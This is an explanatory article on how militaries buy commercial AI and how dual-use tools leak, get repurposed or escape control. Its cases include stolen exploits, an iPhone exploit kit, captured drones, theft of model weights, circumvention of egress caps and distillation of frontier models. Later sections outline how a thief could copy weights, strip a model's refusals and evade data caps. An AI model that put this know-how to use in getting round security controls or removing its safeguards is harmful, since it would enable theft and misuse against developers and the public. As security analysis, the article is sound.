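# Military AI and defence contracting: how dual-use systems leak, are repurposed or escape control

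## How armed forces buy AI, and what "dual-use" means

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces and intelligence agencies use for jobs ranging from filling in travel forms to choosing targets for air strikes. Early systems mostly did one job each. For example, a planning tool that the US military developed in the late 1980s worked out how to move people and supplies. Armed forces now get much of their AI from the companies that sell chatbots to the public. The best-documented buyer is the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, although only Congress can change its legal name.

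A defence contractor is any company that an armed force or intelligence agency pays to develop, supply, host or maintain its systems. Google, OpenAI and Amazon earn most of their money from other customers, but by this definition they are defence contractors, as Lockheed Martin is. The AI developers among them mainly supply access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

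### The two senses of "dual-use"

"Dual-use" has two meanings. In trade and procurement, it describes goods that both civilians and soldiers can use, such as a lorry or a satellite photograph. In biology and computer security, it describes tools or knowledge that can protect people or harm them, whether or not an army is involved. For example, a laboratory method that helps researchers study a virus would also help someone spread it.

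Mythos, a model that finds flaws in software, is dual-use because both civilian software companies and an intelligence agency use it. Its developer, Anthropic, announced in April 2026 that it would deploy the new model for defensive cybersecurity work. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the government, cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, began deploying Mythos at about the same time. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) also mentions the NSA's reported use and the model's reputation for cyber warfare.

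A model that finds software flaws has both protective and harmful uses because defenders and attackers start by asking it for the same thing. To fix a flaw, someone has to find it and usually has to show that it is real. The most convincing demonstration is an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break into a device. A defender then reports the flaw so that the software's maker can repair it, while an attacker keeps it secret and uses it to break in. It is not public whether the NSA uses Mythos for defence, attack or both, but as of January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for Defense Department platforms permitted offensive cyber operations.

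General-purpose models stretch the idea of dual-use further than older goods did. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a paper by a Harvard study group, contrasts them with earlier models, which developers trained for a single task such as recognising images. Buyers can adapt a general-purpose model to many tasks, including military ones, without building anything new. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* quotes 2019 remarks in which Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir, called AI a dual-use technology. Thiel complained that Silicon Valley had long refused to admit this. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but his description of AI as dual-use has held up.

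### From Project Maven to the classified networks

The Pentagon's turn to commercial AI is usually dated to April 2017, when it set up Project Maven. The project aimed to use software to identify vehicles, buildings and people in drone footage, and Google took on part of the work. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel its work on the project. Management refused, Trope recounts, but Google did not seek follow-on contracts. Palantir later took over the project. Its Maven Smart System now combines satellite images, radar, phone locations and social-media data, and helps commanders choose targets.

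Two months after Maven began, Google researchers published the transformer, the design that today's general-purpose models are built on. Google, Meta and OpenAI at first banned military use of their models but later dropped the bans, according to the Belfer Center.

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. A ceiling is the most the government may spend, so total spending on the four awards could be less than $800 million. The office described its policy as "commercial-first" and wanted the companies to develop agents for military work. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools on its own to carry out a task over many steps.

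GenAI.mil followed in December 2025. The web platform offers commercial models to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors for sensitive but unclassified work. It opened with Google's Gemini. By July 2026 it had almost 1.7 million users, according to Kelley (2026) in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reported the arrival of Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026.

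How deeply people use it is harder to judge. The Pentagon said in May that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on it. Yet one official complained in September that they could not build agents on it at all, and that they could get as much done in 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription as in four hours on government systems. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the official anonymously. Perhaps the Pentagon and the official mean different things by "agent", or features vary from user to user.

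Governments handle secret information on classified networks, which are separate from the public internet. The Pentagon grades its cloud systems by "Impact Level". Level 5, which includes GenAI.mil, covers sensitive unclassified data. Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. On 1 May 2026 the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* listed companies that would deploy their AI at Levels 6 and 7: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX was on the list because it now includes xAI (*Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, Senator Warren's office, 2026).

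The announcement was vaguer than the headlines. Breaking Defense reported that some of the eight companies were still finalising their contracts, and the Pentagon gave no dates or sums. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* could not establish which companies already had full authorisation to operate on those networks.

Anthropic was not on the list, although its Claude had been the first frontier model used in classified work, through Palantir. The company and the Pentagon had fallen out over contract limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, estimated that by 10 September 2026 the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other suppliers' models. He said relying on one model had been a mistake.

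*The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, traces the defence revenue of Palantir and of Anduril, which makes drones and surveillance towers. Palantir's rose from $15 million in 2011 to $903 million in 2025, and Anduril's from $27 million in 2019 to $912 million in 2025. Median annual growth between 2016 and 2025 was 54% for Palantir and 143% for Anduril, the fastest rate among the hundred largest defence contractors.

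Percentage growth looks high when the starting figure is small. From those first figures of $15 million and $27 million, the compound rates are roughly 34% a year for Palantir and 80% for Anduril, which is still very fast. Together the two firms took in less than 3% of what Lockheed Martin did in 2025 ($76 billion). They matter more in military AI than their revenue suggests, because other suppliers depend on them. Toh and Ayoub note that two smaller makers of unmanned craft rely on Palantir for key components.

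### Who holds what along the supply chain

A model passes through several organisations between the laboratory and the soldier who uses it, and at each step it matters who holds the model's weights, data and logs. The weights are the numbers learned in training, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model without its developer. The data include what the model was trained on and what users later enter. The logs record what users asked and what the model did.

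The supply chain often starts with publicly funded research. The Pentagon paid for work that led to the page-ranking methods behind Google search, and a 2002 military programme led to Apple's Siri. A research agency normally receives reports and whatever licence it negotiated, while the university or laboratory that does the work keeps the code, the experimental data and logs, and any trained model. Researchers also publish their work, so much of the knowledge becomes public.

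The developer trains the commercial model and holds the original weights and training data. It guards both closely because they are most of what it has to sell. It also builds the safeguards (refusal training, filters and monitoring) meant to stop the model from giving harmful help. In the ordinary commercial service, the developer can watch for harmful use as it happens and sometimes step in.

Integrators connect the model to military data and give users access to it. Palantir does this with the Maven Smart System, so its software handles drone footage, location data and intelligence that the model's developer may never see. Companies that label data also belong in this group. One of them, Enabled Intelligence, won a contract worth up to $700 million that includes turning a US intelligence agency's satellite and drone footage into training material. An integrator may also hold the model's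 weights if the developer delivers the model to it rather than to the government, and its software can keep its own logs.

Cloud hosts supply the computers. Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon have shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion since 2022, and the intelligence agencies have a separate arrangement with the same four and IBM. The running copy of a model's weights, the users' data and the logs all sit on machines like these, regardless of who owns what under the contracts, so all three could leak from a single host at once.

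The military user sends the prompts and receives the answers, and the contract determines how much of this the developer can see. Anthropic and OpenAI have described very different arrangements. The clearest evidence on Anthropic comes from undisputed facts in an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic only delivers the model, to the department or to a prime contractor. It cannot then read the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down, and it can change a deployed model only by training a replacement. Cloud providers and the department test each new model before anyone uses it operationally. Claude Gov, the government version, has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Any review of the monitor's logs is left to the government and its contractors.

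By its own account, OpenAI keeps more control over its models. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company says that its models for classified work run only in the cloud, behind safeguards that it operates and updates. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the models. OpenAI says that this arrangement lets it check independently whether the department respects the agreed limits, but does not say which logs its staff can read. The evidence is the company's description of its own contract, whereas an opponent in court did not challenge the facts about Anthropic.

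The Pentagon often wants more than access. In August 2025 it issued guidance, analysed by Trope, for its contracting officers on intellectual property in AI programmes. Under the guidance, they should consider how to secure rights to weights, training data and documentation. It repeatedly mentions the right to retrain models but does not settle who would do the retraining. If the government buys a model as a delivered product with such rights, it can change the model's behaviour without asking the developer. Under a service contract, the developer keeps that power unless the contract says otherwise. Trope gives the example of a model for aerial reconnaissance that someone later retrains to identify and justify targets for an armed drone.

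### The same chain in China

China integrates its civilian AI sector with its armed forces under a strategy called "military-civil fusion", and Chinese law compels domestic companies to cooperate with state security bodies on request, the Belfer Center reports. A national AI plan of July 2017 covered the economy, society and security together, and since 2020 adopting AI has been an official part of modernising the People's Liberation Army by 2035. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University also used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese commercial developer, to generate military simulations. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so researchers can do this kind of work without a contract with the company and without leaving it any logs. A Chinese developer would find it much harder than an American one to refuse the state a particular use. But a legal duty to cooperate is weak evidence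 of how often officials invoke it, or of who holds the weights and logs in any given Chinese military system.

### Leak, repurposing, misuse and escape from control

These four terms describe different ways a system can end up doing something nobody approved. Suppose an army buys an agent that finds software flaws and approves it only for testing the army's own networks.

- A leak is the passing of a system, its weights or access to it to people not authorised to have it. An employee of the cloud host copies the agent's weights and sells them to a foreign intelligence service.
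- Repurposing is putting a system to a kind of use for which it was not built, tested or approved. A commander short of staff has the agent pick which enemy power stations to attack.
- Misuse is harmful or unlawful use by someone who has authorised access. An analyst on the testing team runs the agent against a former partner's phone.
- Escape from control is a system acting beyond the targets, networks or limits its operators set, without anyone having intended it. The agent, told to test one supply depot, follows a forgotten connection into a civilian hospital's network and breaks in there too.

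If the foreign service that bought the stolen weights uses them to attack a bank, the harm began with a leak. It does not count as misuse here, because the service never had authorised access. The distinction matters because better security might have stopped the theft but would not have stopped the analyst, who did have authorised access. Repurposing, unlike misuse, may be lawful and even sensible, but tests of how well the agent finds flaws in army networks provide very little evidence of how well it chooses power stations.

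A system can escape control without any intent to do so. An error in the list of permitted addresses would be enough to send the agent into the hospital's network. An agent that stays on the depot's network but misses half the flaws has performed badly without escaping control. The distinction needs more care with an autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. If its operators set it to attack tanks in a certain valley and it destroys a tank there, it has stayed within its limits, even though no person chose that tank. If it hits a bus that it has classified as a tank, it has escaped control because the bus was outside the set of targets they specified, even if the cause was an ordinary recognition error.

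## Military tools that are stolen, sold or captured

Intelligence agencies and armed forces lost control of finished tools long before they bought frontier models. The best-documented cases involve exploits. Like a model's weights, an exploit is a file, so a thief can copy it perfectly while the owner keeps the original and may not notice the theft. No public evidence suggests that the stolen exploits described here contained AI. Some of the drones that Ukraine recovers from Russian attacks do carry AI, so they offer more direct evidence of what happens to a lost model.

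### The Trenchant thefts

Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris, finds software flaws, writes exploits for them and sells these only to the US government and close allies. It grew out of two Australian firms, Azimuth and Linchpin Labs. Peter Williams, who stole from Trenchant between 2022 and 2025, was a trusted insider. *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) reports that he worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's equivalent of the NSA, from around 2007 to the mid-2010s, later joined Linchpin Labs, and became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024.

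The journalist Kim Zetter reconstructs the thefts from court papers in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer*. Trenchant kept its sensitive code on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet. This kept outsiders away, but Williams had authorised access. He copied the code onto a portable hard drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney, then moved it to a personal computer. He removed anything that pointed to himself or Trenchant before sending the code to his buyer. This was a leak because he passed the tools to people without authorised access.

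The buyer was Operation Zero, a broker in St Petersburg that advertises the Russian government as one of its customers. Williams first contacted it in April 2022 under the name John Taylor, and he signed a separate contract for each tool. The first was for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency. Another, from December 2023, was for $2 million, in line with a bounty that the broker had advertised publicly. The broker generally paid a lump sum after confirming that the code worked, and owed him more if it kept working. In one case Williams also agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. Buyers want support because exploits stop working when a software maker repairs the flaw or changes something close to it, and the seller then has to find a way round the change.

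Trenchant learned from the FBI in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its code. It put Williams in charge of the internal inquiry, which found no breach of the secure network except that a former employee had connected an air-gapped device to the internet. The company also fired one of Williams's subordinates, who denied leaking anything. Prosecutors say Williams stood by while this man took the blame.

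By then Williams had good reason to know that the tools were spreading. *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (Zetter, 2025) reports that he admitted he had recognised code he wrote and sold being used by a South Korean broker, and that he sold at least one more tool afterwards. He signed a $500,000 contract in June 2025, days before he met FBI agents to discuss the thefts. In July he told the agents that the easiest way to take the code without setting off an alert would have been to download it to something like an external drive. When they confronted him with evidence in August, he admitted that he had done this.

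Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets, covering eight exploit components. On 24 February 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. His contracts promised more than $4 million in total, and he received at least $1.3 million. He stole the components even though he earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant over the same years.

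The size of the loss is uncertain. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* puts it at more than $35 million. That figure seems to come from Williams himself, who told the FBI that two of the eight tools alone had cost Trenchant about that much. The company gave the court its own figures under seal. Zetter reports in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer* that the court eventually ordered him to pay the two companies $10 million, on top of an earlier $1.3 million.

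These sums measure lost business, not harm to people whose devices were broken into, and nobody has published a count of those victims. Prosecutors said the tools could have been used to break into millions of devices, but that figure reflects how widely the vulnerable software is used, not how many attacks took place. Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were unclassified commercial products and that Williams had chosen those he thought least likely to cause harm. But Williams had no control over what the broker did with them.

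The US government sanctioned the broker on the day of the sentencing. The State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) names Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and a company he had set up in the United Arab Emirates. The Treasury listed all three, as well as four associates. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that this was the first use of a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets. The sanctions freeze any property within US reach and bar Americans from doing business with those listed.

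Sanctions may make it harder for the broker to get paid, but they cannot bring back the stolen code. The Treasury alleges that Operation Zero had already resold stolen exploits to at least one unauthorised user, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*. The State Department also thinks that Zelenyuk set up the Emirati company partly to get round earlier sanctions on Russian bank accounts. If so, he could probably get round sanctions again.

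### Coruna's three users

Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones, shows how far a leaked tool can spread. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes 23 exploits in five chains, which together cover versions of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, from 13.0 (September 2019) to 17.2.1 (December 2023).

An attacker needs a chain of exploits because an iPhone has several layers of defence. The phone's owner only has to open a malicious web page for the attack to begin. Hidden code on the page identifies the iPhone model and iOS version, then loads an exploit that runs the attacker's code inside the browser. Further exploits break out of the walled-off area in which the browser runs and take over the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kit then installs spyware.

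Google followed the kit through three users in 2025:

- In February, a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using parts of it in highly targeted operations.
- In the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group placed it on many compromised Ukrainian websites, including shops and suppliers of industrial equipment. The sites delivered it only to selected iPhone users in one area.
- By the end of the year, a group operating from China for money was using it on a very large set of fake finance and cryptocurrency sites, which attacked vulnerable iPhones anywhere in the world.

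The third group helped the investigators by mistakenly deploying a debugging version of the kit on one site, with the developers' internal names, including Coruna, still in the code. The spyware that the kit installed looked for cryptocurrency wallets and for notes containing words such as "bank account", which a surveillance company would not normally want. Its log messages were in Chinese, and Google suspects that a language model wrote some of the comments in its code.

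Google established what the kit contained and who was using it when, but said it was unclear how the kit passed from one user to the next. It inferred that there is an active market in second-hand exploits. Its report did not name the kit's maker.

*Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) collects the main claims that Coruna is of American origin. Rocky Cole, a co-founder of the phone-security company iVerify, told *Wired* that English speakers appeared to have written the code and that it resembled modules publicly attributed to the US government. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed Coruna, at least in part. Both had known the company's iPhone tools, so they could have recognised one, but they spoke anonymously and nobody has published documents to support them.

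Kaspersky's *Coruna* adds some technical evidence about the exploit kit's origin. The Russian security company had earlier discovered Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign against iPhones, through suspicious traffic on its own office Wi-Fi. One of the kit's five kernel exploits is an updated version of one used in that campaign. All five share the same underlying code, so Kaspersky concluded that the kit was designed as a whole, not assembled from parts bought or found. This is good evidence for a single, well-funded development team, but it does not identify the team, and Kaspersky does not name one.

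No public evidence shows that Williams sold Coruna. The court papers do not identify the eight components he stole, so nobody outside the case can match them to the kit's 23 exploits. The dates are compatible with a link, because he was selling to a Russian broker until June 2025 and a suspected Russian group was using Coruna that summer. But the earliest known user was a surveillance company's customer, and no one has explained how that company would have got the kit from Operation Zero, or whether it had another source. Even if Trenchant did build Coruna, someone else could have leaked it. TechCrunch's account of how the US lost control of the kit remains speculation, as Schneier calls it.

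### How long a patched exploit stays useful

Apple had already patched every flaw that Coruna used by the time Google saw the kit in action, according to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026). Apple released the patch for the newest of the kit's browser flaws on 22 January 2024, more than a year before Google first caught part of the kit. Coruna still worked on phones whose owners had not installed the update. SecurityWeek reported that iVerify described the result as the first publicly observed mass exploitation of iPhones.

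The attacks continued after they were publicized. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes a criminal operation that buys online advertisements and sends people who tap on them to pages loaded with exploits. Roshan and Stein linked it to more than 480 advertising domains between May and November 2026, with targets in over 47 countries. One of the operation's servers exposed its source code, which checks each visitor's version of iOS and picks one of four exploit kits, including Coruna for older phones and a newer kit called DarkSword for some later ones. The code also credits each stolen wallet to the sales channel that brought in the victim.

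DarkSword spread even faster. Researchers disclosed it in March 2026, and within a week a newer version was on the public code-sharing site GitHub. *An Instagram ad was all it took* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a case in which an iPhone infection began as soon as an advertisement loaded while the phone's owner was scrolling. It also describes DeadTag, an operation that controls expired web domains from which thousands of websites still load code, apparently without their owners' knowledge. DeadTag sold some of those websites' traffic to a group using both kits. The websites together receive an estimated 135 million visits a month, but this figure does not measure attacks, and the researchers did not report how many phones were infected.

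iVerify found signs of spyware in nearly one in 900 scans of consumers' iPhones. The rate among all iPhones may well be lower, since people who scan their phones are more likely to suspect a problem. On 30 November 2026 WhatsApp announced that it would make users of vulnerable iPhones update iOS. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026) thinks Coruna and DarkSword are the likely reason, although WhatsApp did not name them. If so, a company was having to push people into installing a repair almost three years after Apple had issued it.

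### The Shadow Brokers, WannaCry and NotPetya

A leak in 2017 did far more measurable damage. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had begun publishing hacking tools in August 2016, and on 14 April 2017 it released a set of exploits for Microsoft Windows. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. The NSA has never publicly confirmed that the tools were its own, but Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in May 2017 that they had been stolen from the agency. *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and had warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, a month before the leak.

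Many organisations had not installed the patch when WannaCry struck on 12 May, four weeks after EternalBlue was leaked. WannaCry encrypted a computer's files and demanded a ransom. It used EternalBlue to spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything. Europol, the European Union's police agency, counted more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries. Estimates of the worldwide damage range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. In England, the health department put the cost to the National Health Service at £92 million and estimated that hospitals had cancelled about 19,000 appointments. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, limited the damage by finding a web address that worked as an off switch. The US and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

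NotPetya followed on 27 June 2017. The attackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, from which it spread to companies around the world. It looked like ransomware, but it gave victims no working way to recover their files. The shipping company Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million. Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, later confirmed to *Wired* an official estimate of $10 billion in total damage. The US and British governments attributed the attack to the Russian military.

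EternalBlue accounts for only part of that $10 billion, because NotPetya also collected passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to log in to others, including patched ones. WannaCry depended much more directly on the leaked exploit. Still, according to these governments, two hostile states had used an American tool in attacks that hit America's allies within 11 weeks of its release.

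It is not publicly known how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. Harold Martin, a contractor who had worked at the NSA, went to prison for keeping a huge amount of secret material at his home, but prosecutors never charged him with passing any of it to the group. As with Williams and Coruna, no public proof connects the convicted insider to the leak.

EternalBlue was so destructive partly because it suited programs that spread by themselves, whereas Coruna works only when a victim loads a web page. The number of unpatched machines also affects how much harm a leaked tool will do, but it is a poor guide on its own.

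### Captured and copied drones

Armed forces also lose tools by using them. A drone may crash, run out of fuel, lose its signal to jamming or fail to explode. The other side can then collect the wreck, identify the parts and copy whatever is useful. Iran did this after it obtained an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in December 2011. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that the Israeli military said was modelled on the RQ-170.

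The US has since copied an Iranian design. The Shahed-136 is a cheap, triangular, long-range drone that explodes on its target. Russia has fired it at Ukrainian cities since 2022 and now makes its own version. US officials said that the American military had obtained a Shahed and reverse-engineered it. The Arizona company SpektreWorks makes the resulting drone, LUCAS, which costs about $35,000. In December 2025 US Central Command announced that it had based a squadron of them in the Middle East, within reach of Iran.

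The US mainly copied the shape of Iran's Shahed drone and Iran's way of fighting cheaply. Engineers can measure a wing or an engine and build another, but they have little reason to copy the enemy's electronics if they can make better ones. The basic Shahed also had little onboard intelligence worth taking, since it flew to coordinates its operators had entered before launch.

Newer Russian drones carry more computing power. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service published an analysis of captured V2U attack drones. Each had a Chinese-made minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a module that civilian firms use in robots and industrial cameras. According to the Ukrainians, the V2U can search for and select targets by itself, and it probably navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the ground. The hardware shows that the drone had a computer capable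 of this. Analysts would find it much harder to judge from a wreck how well the software chose its targets, and the published account comes from a party to the war.

Whether a captor can extract the AI from a weapon depends on where the model is stored and how its makers protected it. A drone that has to find targets while its radio link is jammed must carry its model on board. A model that recognises vehicles in camera images may take up only a few tens of megabytes on ordinary storage chips. If the chips survive the crash and are not encrypted, an engineer can copy the model's weights. Encryption makes this much harder if the key is locked inside the processor. There seems to be no public case of an army extracting a model from a captured drone and using it in one of its own.

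A captured targeting model might not be worth reusing for attacks. A Russian model trained to find Ukrainian vehicles through one camera would need retraining to find Russian vehicles through another, and free image-recognition models are already a good starting point for that work. A captured model may be more useful for defence. Engineers could test it on thousands of pictures of nets, paint and decoys to see what fools it, then use what works on their own vehicles.

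Capturing a drone would not normally expose a frontier model, because these models are too large to run on a drone's computer. They run on servers far from the front, so an enemy who captures a soldier's laptop gets at most temporary access to the model. Drones carry small models instead because jamming would cut them off from a remote one.

### What carries over to AI models

Exploits are a better guide than drones to what would happen if someone stole a frontier model, because the thing of value is the file itself. Several lessons carry over:

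- An air gap does not stop an insider. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and a fast drive could copy it in roughly half an hour. A transfer of that size should be easier to notice than the theft of an exploit, provided that someone other than the thief is watching.
- The original thief soon loses control of the copies. Williams saw his code turn up with a broker he had not dealt with, and a buyer of stolen weights could resell them just as easily.
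- New holders adapt what they get. Coruna ended up with spyware that emptied cryptocurrency wallets. Someone who holds a model's weights can retrain it and remove its refusals.
- Investigators may never work out where a leaked tool came from, even after they have a full copy and a convicted thief.

Other features of exploits have no counterpart in models, and most of these differences make a stolen model the more lasting problem:

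- Patching ends an exploit's life on every device that installs the repair. Copied weights keep working, because they run on the thief's own computers and do not depend on a flaw in anyone else's. The developer has nothing to patch.
- An attacker has to send an exploit to the victim, which is how Google and Kaspersky got their copies of Coruna. A stolen model can stay on its holder's machines. The victim sees only what it produces, such as a convincing email or a new exploit, and may not be able to tell which model was involved.
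- An exploit needs upkeep, which is why Operation Zero agreed to pay Williams for support. A model needs none to go on doing what it did on the day of the theft, although it loses value as better ones appear.
- A frontier model is expensive to run. A criminal can serve Coruna from a cheap web server, whereas a large model needs a set of advanced chips, whose sale abroad may require an export licence. This would shut out many small criminal groups, but not a large state.
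- An exploit works only against particular versions of particular software. A stolen model that is good at finding flaws could examine software written after the theft, so its holder could replace each exploit as defenders patched it. Defenders with a model at least as good could look for the same flaws first, but they would still have to get people to install the repairs.

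## Theft of AI models and of access to them

Someone who wants an AI model's abilities without its developer's permission has three ways to get them. They can copy the weights and run the model on their own computers. They can get into a copy that someone else is running. Or they can ask the model a huge number of questions and train their own model on its answers. A developer can usually shut out intruders once it notices them, but it cannot take back copied weights or an imitation model.

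### Stolen weights

A thief who gets a model's weights has the whole model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The thief can also stop the model from refusing requests, and the developer cannot see what the copy does or switch it off.

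The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. But RAND had already pointed to one or possibly two irreversible leaks of leading models. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model. Apparently neither leak required a break-in, because the files came from people who had received them legitimately.

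The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none have happened. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state operations they knew of had never become public.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. An intruder with a connection that carries 100 megabits (100 million bits) a second could copy the whole model in about 22 hours.

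If the data centre lets out only 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft takes 100 days, which gives defenders much longer to notice it. The cap also works no matter how the intruder got in because, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, nobody can steal more data than leaves the data centre.

The cap on outgoing data must leave room for what legitimate users need to receive. A 500-word page is about 3 kilobytes of plain text, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an average user generates ten such pages a day. A classified network with 10,000 such users would need to send out about 300 megabytes a day. At that rate, stealing a terabyte would take about nine years, even if the thief used the whole allowance. With 1.7 million users, roughly the number on GenAI.mil in July 2026, the allowance would be 51 gigabytes a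 day and the theft would take about 20 days. A cap therefore suits a small, closed deployment much better than a mass service. Images, video and agents that move large files would all need a larger allowance than text.

Brown and colleagues also found that compression could cut the time a theft takes from months to days, so a cap based on a model's uncompressed size may be too loose. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought caps incredibly useful and no great burden on legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Perhaps some were thinking of large public services and others of small internal ones.

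A cap on network traffic doesn't stop someone from copying data to a portable drive, which is how Peter Williams took exploits from Trenchant's air-gapped network. A fast drive would cut the 100 days to about half an hour. Protection against this depends on who can enter the room, whether the machines accept drives, and whether anyone is ever alone with the machines. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI developers, calls for both hardware that caps outgoing data and a rule that people work in pairs in the most sensitive areas.

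Models have to be carried into air-gapped military networks on physical media, because nobody can download them there. According to *The classified frontier* (2026), a blog commentary, an OpenAI representative and armed guards took the weights of o3, then the company's leading reasoning model, to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases in May 2025. Every delivery adds a copy that someone has to guard. Encryption makes a stolen drive useless to a thief without the key, but the computer that runs the model has to decrypt the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want decryption to happen only inside the AI chip, out of reach of the rest of the machine. They say current commercial chips do not yet fully meet their requirements.

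### Imitation

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. It is a normal technique, as the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee. Google, for example, distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

An imitator gets a new model that behaves somewhat like the original. The imitator controls this model completely and does not have to copy the original's safeguards. The developer can close the accounts used to ask the questions, but the imitator keeps the answers already collected and any model trained on them.

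There is much more public evidence of imitation than of stolen weights. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes campaigns disclosed in February 2026 that used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of similar campaigns. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

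The developers can count suspicious accounts and exchanges in their own logs, so their figures for volume are fairly reliable. It is much harder to tell how much ability the imitators gained. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said distillation lets foreign companies release models that *appear* to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Brown and colleagues note that models distilled through questions alone typically perform significantly worse than the original. The accusers also have something to gain, since American developers compete with these companies.

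Caps on outgoing data do little to prevent imitation. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 64 gigabytes of text, roughly a sixteenth of the terabyte. All of it would leave as normal answers to apparently ordinary customers.

Outsiders trying to imitate a model cannot query it on a classified network, but they can query its commercial version, if there is one. Just Security raises the concern that the abilities they extract could then reach the Chinese armed forces through military-civil fusion.

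### The Claude Mythos access

In April 2026 a small group of people used Claude Mythos Preview without permission. The model was available through a commercial, non-military programme. Anthropic had announced it on 7 April but limited access to 11 outside partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and about 40 other organisations, because the model could also help attackers.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) was the first to report, on 21 April, that a handful of members of a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg's source was an unnamed person familiar with the matter, who provided documents, screenshots and a live demonstration.

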